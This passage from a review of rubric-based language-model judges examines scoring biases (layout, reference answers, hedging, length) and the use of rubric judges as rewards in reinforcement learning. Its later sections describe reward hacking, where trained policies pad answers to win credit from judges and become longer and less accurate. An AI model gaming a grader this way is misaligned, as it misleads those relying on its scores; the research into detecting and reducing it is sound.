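One response is to stop asking the judge for an overall verdict. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, have a language model turn the rubric into a small program before it receives any answers. The judge then scores each criterion separately, and the program combines the scores by fixed rules. For example, it can average factuality and completeness and cap the result if the answer is unsafe. Because the program computes the overall score from the criterion scores, the mismatch that Feuer and colleagues measured cannot occur.

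Chen and colleagues compared this with asking for one score, as Prometheus does. They used the same judge (GPT-OSS-120B) and rubric text for both. The share of scores that exactly matched the reference score rose by 6.75 percentage points on questions about common misconceptions, 4.8 on HelpSteer2, 1.0 on BiGGen Bench and 0.6 on news summaries. But on the summaries, the correlation with the reference scores fell from 0.441 to 0.392.

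How a judge combines criteria therefore matters somewhat, even when the rubric's wording stays the same. But the program cannot correct a biased criterion score. If padding raises completeness by one point and completeness makes up half of the total, the padded answer still gains half a point. Someone looking for bias can, however, easily find the criterion responsible.

### Order, labels and reference scores

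A rubric's layout should not affect the score. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) varied the layout of a prompt adapted from Prometheus 2. They listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, and they replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or with Roman numerals. Separately, they added a reference answer worth 5. The table shows the percentage of scores on BiGGen Bench that differed from those under the ordinary prompt, which lists the scores from 1 to 5 and has no reference answer.

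| Judge | 5 down to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |

Reversing the order changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores and almost a quarter of GPT-4o's. Most of these changes were small, and GPT-4o's averaged 1.2 points. Li and colleagues turned off random sampling but don't report how often a score changes when the same prompt is sent again, so some of the changes may not be due to the reversal.

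These changes had much less effect on accuracy. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench was 0.615 with the ordinary prompt and between 0.606 and 0.630 with the other orders and labels. Qwen3-8B's fell from 0.542 to 0.511 with a random order but rose to 0.559 with a descending one. So a judge can change many individual scores and still agree with people about equally well, because the new scores are wrong about as often as the old ones. This instability is tolerable when ranking models over thousands of answers, but much less so when grading a single essay.

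Li and colleagues recommend using a stronger judge, since stronger judges were usually more stable, and trying descending order or letter grades in the rubric. The evidence for changing the order or labels is weak. Letter grades slightly improved DeepSeek-V3's agreement with people and slightly reduced GPT-4o's on BiGGen Bench. They also advise against random order because it makes the rubric less coherent, yet GPT-4o's best correlation on BiGGen Bench came from a random order. They mention averaging several scores and training on debiased data as possible remedies, but tested neither.

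The reference answer changed the most scores, mostly for the better. Reference answers worth 5 gave the judges their best or nearly best agreement with human scores. To test other values, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write reference answers deserving a 1, 2, 3 or 4, with one model writing and the other checking. When shown these lower-scoring references, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give the answer they were grading the same score as the reference.

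The score attached to the reference answer may not be the only cause, because the experiment also changed the text, and a reference worth 2 is a worse answer than one worth 5. Attaching different scores to the same text would separate the two effects. Whatever the cause, the safest choice for now is a reference answer that deserves full marks, as in Prometheus.

All five judges were general models. An evaluator model trained on 100,000 examples in one layout might score more consistently than they do in that layout, but less consistently in any other. Prometheus 2's poor results with unfamiliar prompts suggest this.

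### Telling a judge not to penalise hedging

The most direct test of whether instructions can reduce decisiveness bias comes from simulated job interviews. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* had seven language models score hedged and confident versions of answers to software engineering interview questions. Each model ran 20 ten-question interviews with hedged answers and 20 with confident ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, hedged answers averaged 2.610 and confident ones 3.276, a gap of two-thirds of a point. The gap was widest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 1.3 points.

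The paper then tested three "debiasing frameworks", none of which is a new rubric. The judges already had a rubric with five described levels, and the hedging penalty appeared in spite of it. The interventions were:

- **An instruction.** The prompt told the judge to give equally strong answers the same rating even if one was hedged.
- **Reasoning and examples.** The judge also had to explain its score, after seeing three pairs of direct and hedged answers that should score the same.
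- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained the model to treat the two versions of an answer alike.

The average after fine-tuning covers only five of the seven models because the two largest could not be trained. The right-hand column allows a fair comparison.

| Condition | Average gap, all seven models | Average gap, the five trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.666 | 0.551 |
| Instruction | 0.596 | 0.485 |
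| Reasoning and examples | 0.516 | 0.421 |
| Fine-tuning | – | 0.228 |

The instruction removed only about a tenth of the gap, and the gap grew for Command R+ and OLMoE. Reasoning and examples helped more on average but widened the gap for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning cut the gap by 59% for the five models that received it. The paper's figure of 66% comes from comparing those five models with all seven.

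The smaller gap after fine-tuning needs careful reading. The training loss is

L = 0.5 L_score + 0.5 L_dist + 0.2 L_hidden + 0.1 L_reg

L_score is the squared difference between the scores for the hedged and confident versions. L_dist compares the probabilities that the model gives to each score, and L_hidden compares its internal representations of the two answers. L_reg grows with the square of both scores, so it pushes them down. No term rewards a correct score, so a model could minimize the loss by giving every answer a 1, which would also reduce the gap to zero. A low gap is therefore an improvement only if the judge can still tell strong answers from weak ones.

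Part of the original gap may also be deserved. When asked how they balance several projects, the hedged candidate says they try to "prioritize tasks based on urgency and impact" and keep track of deadlines. The confident candidate also sets clear priorities, but mentions using task management tools as well. Under a rubric that rewards examples, this extra detail could justify a higher score. The judge was also told to treat "I always take initiative" and "I try to take initiative" as equal, but the first claims more, so a judge that learns to ignore the difference also learns to ignore what the candidate is claiming.

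### Telling a judge not to reward length

Several judge prompts contain a similar instruction about length. The one Feuer and colleagues used tells the judge not to favour longer responses. It also states that "Short answers typically score higher on correctness", which could easily lead a judge to mark long answers down. They used this wording throughout and never compared it with a prompt that lacked it, so their results don't show what effect either sentence had.

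In Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 study, the judges penalised padding after being told to ignore length. The instruction may have caused the penalty, reduced it or had no effect. Running the same padded pairs with and without the instruction would show which, and would take little extra work. If the interview results carry over, the instruction alone will have a modest effect that varies in direction between models.

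### Checklists and scales

A rubric can also be a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Specific questions leave less room for vague impressions to affect the score. For the rent cap question, the criteria suggested earlier could become four questions about whether a reply covers the effects on current tenants, the effects on future tenants, the effects on owners, and what the choice depends on. The balanced reply would then score four out of four and the one-sided reply would score one, with or without padding.

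Checklists can still favor long answers. A judge biased toward length may pass a reply that only mentions owners in passing on the item "explains the effect on owners". On a scale, the same bias might turn a 3 into a 4. A checklist reduces the influence of length only if most answers clearly pass or clearly fail each item. A long list of details can also build in a preference for the reply that covers the most of them.

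The items can also reward appropriate uncertainty. For a medical reply, an item might be whether the reply says that the symptoms have several possible causes. For an emergency, the item could instead be whether the reply plainly tells the user to call an ambulance. Each item rewards the degree of confidence that the case warrants, so the judge doesn't need a general rule on whether hedging is good.

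*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested the same language-model judges on yes-or-no rubrics and on rubrics scored by levels. On yes-or-no items for students' chemistry answers and for medical chatbot replies from the benchmark HealthBench, the three cheaper commercial judges matched the human label 70% to 80% of the time. On rubrics scored by levels, they matched it only 14% to 30% of the time for language learners' essays, but 65% to 72% of the time for long answers to questions from Reddit. These results don't establish that yes-or-no rubrics are better, because the material differs and a guess is more likely to be right when there are only two options.

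On average, these judges gave answers lower scores than people did in six of the seven sets scored by levels. The paper suggests that the human raters may have followed conventions that the rubric did not state, such as how generous to be with a 4. A yes-or-no item leaves less room for such conventions, though a vague one like "Is the explanation clear?" still leaves plenty. A proper test would have the same judge apply level-based and yes-or-no versions of one rubric to the same answers, before and after those answers are padded or hedged.

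### One rubric rewritten

The rubric from the interview study shows how ordinary wording can favour length and commitment. The judge uses it to rate an answer's "clarity, relevance, and depth" on five levels, each with a description. The table compares a shortened version of those levels with a possible rewrite for questions about how a candidate works.

| Score | Levels in the study, shortened | Rewritten levels |
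|---|---|---|
| 5 | Shows competence accurately, consistently and independently; all good examples | Describes an approach that would work, gives a sound reason for it, and is as certain as the facts allow |
| 4 | Shows competence in most situations with minimal guidance; many good examples | Describes an approach that would work and gives a sound reason, but overstates or understates one point |
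| 3 | Competent in familiar tasks but needs guidance with new ones; some good examples | Describes an approach that would work, without a sound reason |
| 2 | Inconsistent even with repeated guidance; few good examples | Describes an approach that would work only in part |
| 1 | Fails to show competence; no good examples | Describes no approach, or one that would not work |

The new levels would come with two notes: repeating a point or adding examples does not change the score, and phrases such as "I think" count only when they change what the candidate claims.

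The original levels go from "no" examples to "few", "some" and "many", which rewards longer answers up to a score of 4. They also include how independently the candidate works, which can't be judged from a two-sentence reply, so the judge may go by how sure the candidate sounds instead. The rewritten levels are based on what is in the text. Both replies about balancing several projects describe a workable approach without giving a reason for it, so both should get a 3 under the rewritten levels.

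The rewrite changes what the interview measures, and an employer who wants detailed examples may reasonably prefer the original.

Researchers have tested only parts of this rewrite. The note about "I think" resembles the interview study's instruction, which removed about a tenth of the gap. Murugadoss and colleagues compared full score descriptions with a bare criterion name, but measured only agreement with people. None of these studies removed words such as "depth" and "many" from a rubric and measured whether padding then raised scores less.

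Such a test would give a judge plain and padded versions of the same answers under both rubrics. The quantity to compare is

bias under a rubric = average score of padded answers − average score of plain answers

If padding raises the average score from 3.0 to 3.6 under the old rubric wording and from 2.8 to 3.0 under the new wording, the bias has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2. Counting how many scores changed would be misleading, since just reordering the descriptions changes about a quarter of them. The test would also need answers of clearly different quality, because a useless judge that gives every answer a 3 would show no bias by this measure.

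Researchers would learn the most about rubric training by running the same test on an evaluator model and its base model. If the training teaches a model to follow its rubric, the new wording should reduce the evaluator's bias more than the base model's.

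## Rubric judges used as rewards in training

A model trained on a judge's scores tries out thousands of answers and learns from the ones that score highest, so it tends to find any feature that the judge overrates. Five recent studies trained models on rubric scores. Two measured answer length, and both found that it grew a great deal. None directly measured whether the answers became more assertive. All five used general models prompted to grade, so none tested whether an evaluator trained on rubrics would be a safer source of reward.

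### The training loop

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method that the later studies build on. The model being trained is called the "policy". Each training round has four steps.

1. The policy writes several answers to the same question (16 in this study).
2. The judge checks each answer against a rubric written for that question and marks every item as met or not met.
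3. A formula turns the marks into one reward between 0 and 1.
4. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The formula in the third step is

R = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets item j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the item's weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls (mistakes to avoid) 0.9. The fourth step uses GRPO, the method that Zhou and colleagues used to train judges. It converts each reward into an advantage:

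Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward for the question) / standard deviation of those rewards

One of the published rubrics scores answers about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The full calculated dose is 780 mEq, but the safe recommendation is about 150 mEq over the first four hours. The rubric's seven items have a total weight of 5.3. A two-sentence answer that gives the safe dose, the reason for it and a warning about overcorrection earns 2.6, or 0.49 of the total. An answer that never gives the safe dose could earn 2.9, or 0.55, by stating the formula, repeating the patient's figures, commenting on the base deficit and including the same warning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, since an answer can make up for missing a critical item by meeting easier ones.

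Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, but it leaves the weighting to the judge, so a general impression of thoroughness can affect the score.

### How padding pays

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items and a short answer meets five of them, for a reward of 0.50. Each sentence of padding has a 3% chance of making the judge tick one more item. With ten extra sentences, about 74% of answers gain nothing, but the average gain is 0.3 items, or 0.03 in reward.

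A bias of 0.03 would be hard to notice in a test of the judge. In training, its effect depends on its size relative to the other differences in reward between answers to the same question. If rewards for those answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, padding adds 0.3 to an answer's advantage on average. Suppose each update raises the log-odds of padding by half that amount, 0.15. A policy that initially pads 5% of its answers will pad about half of them after 20 updates and 95% after 40. Adding still more sentences will then raise the reward until they stop earning rubric items or the answer reaches a length limit.

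These rates are invented, but judges do give undeserved credit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared judges' marks with the majority verdict of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited an item in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical answers and 19.8% on scientific ones.

### Who supplied the reward

The other three studies are more recent than *Rubrics as Rewards*. Shen and colleagues used their improved rubrics for training as well as judging. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, asked whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, kept the rubrics fixed and changed the judge. (Soumik's study of judge prompts has the same main title.)

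| Study | Judge | Main policy | Training questions | Answer length after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Medicine, science | Not in the main results |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B | General chat | Not in the main results |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Medicine, science | Much longer |
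| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B | Medicine, science | Not reported |
| Liu and colleagues | Five models in turn | Qwen3-4B-Base | Medicine, science | 1.9 to 2.9 times as long |

Some of these judges, such as GPT-OSS-120B, have open weights, but none is a specialised evaluator like Prometheus or Selene Mini. Gunjal and colleagues leave specialised evaluators to future work, but Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues on training rubric-based reward models for this purpose.

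Replacing a general judge with an existing evaluator such as Prometheus 2 could easily make matters worse, because a policy would have many chances during training to learn to exploit the evaluator's bias toward long, confidently worded responses.

### Gains in quality

Rubric rewards seem to improve models on the benchmarks. Gunjal and colleagues report that models trained with them scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than models trained with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%.

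A smaller experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. A policy trained with the plain 1-to-10 score reached 23.9% on HealthBench questions. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and a rubric written without a reference answer raised it to 32.0%. A rubric written from a reference answer did best, at 35.9%. Using one fixed list of general criteria for every question did worse than using rubrics written for each question.

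GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded HealthBench in these experiments, so the policy may have learned what this particular judge scores highly. The GPQA gain is smaller but harder to explain that way, because GPQA questions have fixed answers.

Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o draft rubric items after seeing eight sample answers. Whenever more than two samples met an item, GPT-4o split it into narrower ones. The resulting rewards raised Qwen3-4B's overall score on BiGGen Bench from 77.9% to 82.8% and Llama's from 67.0% to 71.1%. Rewards from the same judge without a rubric gave scores of 78.5% and 66.3%, respectively. The reward rose by as much as 160% during training, but that increase is weak evidence of higher quality because each method's reward comes from its own rubrics.

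Their method also gives less weight to items that tend to be met together. The weights are proportional to Σ^(−1/2) multiplied by a column of ones, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the item scores. If two items have a correlation of 0.8, a third is unrelated to both, and all three have equal variance, the first two get weights of about 0.75 each and the third gets 1. This should limit the reward for padding that satisfies several similar items. It doesn't help if padding raises the scores on all items equally, because the weights then stay equal.

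The method also discards any item that favours a weak model's answers over GPT-4o's. This step could work against concise or cautious answers, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail where people prefer brevity or well-calibrated uncertainty.

### Accurate judges and useful judges

Zhang and colleagues found that the most accurate judge doesn't always train the best policy. They compared judges that marked each rubric item true or false with judges that scored it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the 0-to-10 scores were less accurate in all four settings, as measured against three stronger models, but training on them produced a better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Most of the gains were small. For Qwen3-1.7B, switching from true-or-false marks to 0-to-10 scores raised the result from 0.261 to 0.269 on HealthBench and from 0.557 to 0.589 on ResearchQA, a benchmark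 of scholarly questions.

This is probably because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same question. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them, which happens less often with finer marks.

Finer scoring scales could also reward padding more often. A sentence that only touches on a rubric item may score nothing under a true-or-false rule but 2 out of 10 on a scale. Zhang and colleagues don't report the length or tone of the answers, so it is unclear whether this happened.

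They also found that a judge usually trained a better policy when it gave its verdict before its explanation, an order that did best in 12 of 16 settings. Prometheus learned to write its feedback first, so its format may not be ideal for rewards, though a model trained on one order might do worse with the other.

### Longer answers with the same rubrics

Liu and colleagues give the clearest figures on length. The table covers the untrained policy and four of the five judges on 1,000 HealthBench questions.

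| Judge used in training | HealthBench score | Average length in characters | Answers of 4,000 characters or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.310 | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.208 | 4,742 | 97.0% |

Answers got longer under every judge. The rubrics and training settings were the same, so the differences between rows probably come from the judges, although each row seems to be based on a single training run.

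GPT-OSS-120B's low score is misleading because the test cut answers off after 1,024 tokens, and nearly all of this policy's answers reached that limit. On the full English set, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the policy scored 0.322, third among the five. Its answers weren't worse than the untrained model's overall, but they were probably even longer than the table shows.

Part of the growth may come from the training method. Shen and colleagues explain that standard GRPO divides each answer's training signal by the answer's length. A bad answer with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens but −0.0025 if it has 400, so training discourages long bad answers less. Shen and colleagues used a variant without this division. Liu and colleagues also used no penalty for moving away from the original model, so the policy could drift towards long answers.

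### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two ways a policy can earn reward without improving. The judge can credit a rubric item that the answer doesn't meet, or the answer can meet the rubric items and still be worse.

To measure the first problem, they calculated the share of items newly satisfied by the policy that all three models on a stronger panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rejected. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The most common mistakes were accepting an answer that had only one of two required elements and accepting one that only touched on the right topic, both of which can reward padding.

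A better judge therefore helps with the first problem, but much less with the second. After a model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the panel preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it had no rubric. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

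One possible reason is how the rubrics were weighted. Items that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that check correctness or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of items that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell slightly for the second. Answers became much longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

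Some of the panel's preference for the untrained model could come from a bias against length, like that of the 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study. But that bias would not directly explain the trained model's lower marks for factual correctness, and the trained model also made more false claims in a separate count.

GPT-OSS-120B was the more accurate judge in this study, but in Liu and colleagues' study, training with it as the judge led to the longest answers. Although the studies used different policies, their results suggest that a judge can apply a rubric well and still train a model to write too much.

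### Whether answers became more assertive

No study counted hedges or expressions of certainty before and after training. Rubric rewards could make answers either more cautious or more decisive. Many rubrics reward disclaimers, which a policy can learn to add to every answer. A judge that penalizes hedging would push the policy towards firmer wording.

Liu and colleagues' results offer some indirect evidence that the policies did not learn to sound sure of everything. HealthBench sorts some questions by how much uncertainty they involve. All five policies scored higher than the untrained model both on questions with no uncertainty (by 0.061 to 0.102) and on questions where more information could reduce the uncertainty (by 0.053 to 0.091). If the grader was fair, a policy that sounded sure of everything should have done badly on the second group.

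On clear emergencies, however, all five policies scored lower than the untrained model, by 0.011 to 0.063. Liu and colleagues don't examine why the scores fell. One guess is that the best reply to an emergency is often a short, firm instruction to get help, and a policy trained to cover more points may obscure that instruction with extra detail.

### Remedies during training

The most direct remedy for length bias is to lower the reward as answers get longer. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Liu and colleagues' length penalty reduced the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314. Some of that gain may come from fewer answers being cut off by the test's length limit. A length penalty also applies equally to padding and useful detail.

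They got a similar reduction, to 1,629 characters, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The score hardly changed (0.295). The paper's text gives lower character counts than its table for both the LoRA policy and the fully trained one, but the reduction is large either way. LoRA may work simply by limiting how much the policy learns. Policies trained with it scored the same 0.295 with two different single judges and with a pair of judges, whereas fully trained policies scored differently depending on the judges used.

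Negative rubric items have less support. Gunjal and colleagues' policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench questions both with and without pitfall items. They suggest that language models have trouble predicting which mistakes matter. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric also penalizes an answer for leaving out a warning, so it encourages more text. An item that penalizes padding might do better. In the ten-item example, padding gained 0.03, so a penalty of 0.1 for irrelevant material would outweigh that gain on average if the judge caught the padding more than 30% of the time. None of the five studies tested such an item separately.

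Using two judges can remove some unreliable rewards. Liu and colleagues gave more weight to the more confident judge and ignored answers on which the two strongly disagreed. This raised the HealthBench score to 0.364, from 0.339 with the best single judge. But if both judges score long answers too highly, they will agree, and the filter will keep those answers.

Other proposals change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) mitigates reward hacking by leaving out a random subset of items at each step, so the policy's target keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. Researchers have also proposed updating rubrics as the policy changes and training reward models on causal rubrics, which are meant to make the reward more robust. Liu and colleagues describe both ideas as complementary to their own but tested neither, and Mahmoud and colleagues list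 online updates and targeted negative items as next steps. The effect of these changes on length or tone has therefore not yet been shown in the settings where the growth occurred.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment that adds a known bias to a rubric judge and tracks when the policy starts to exploit it. Researchers could use it to test a remedy for decisiveness bias by adding only a preference for firm wording, training the same policy with and without the remedy, and counting how often its answers express certainty or doubt.
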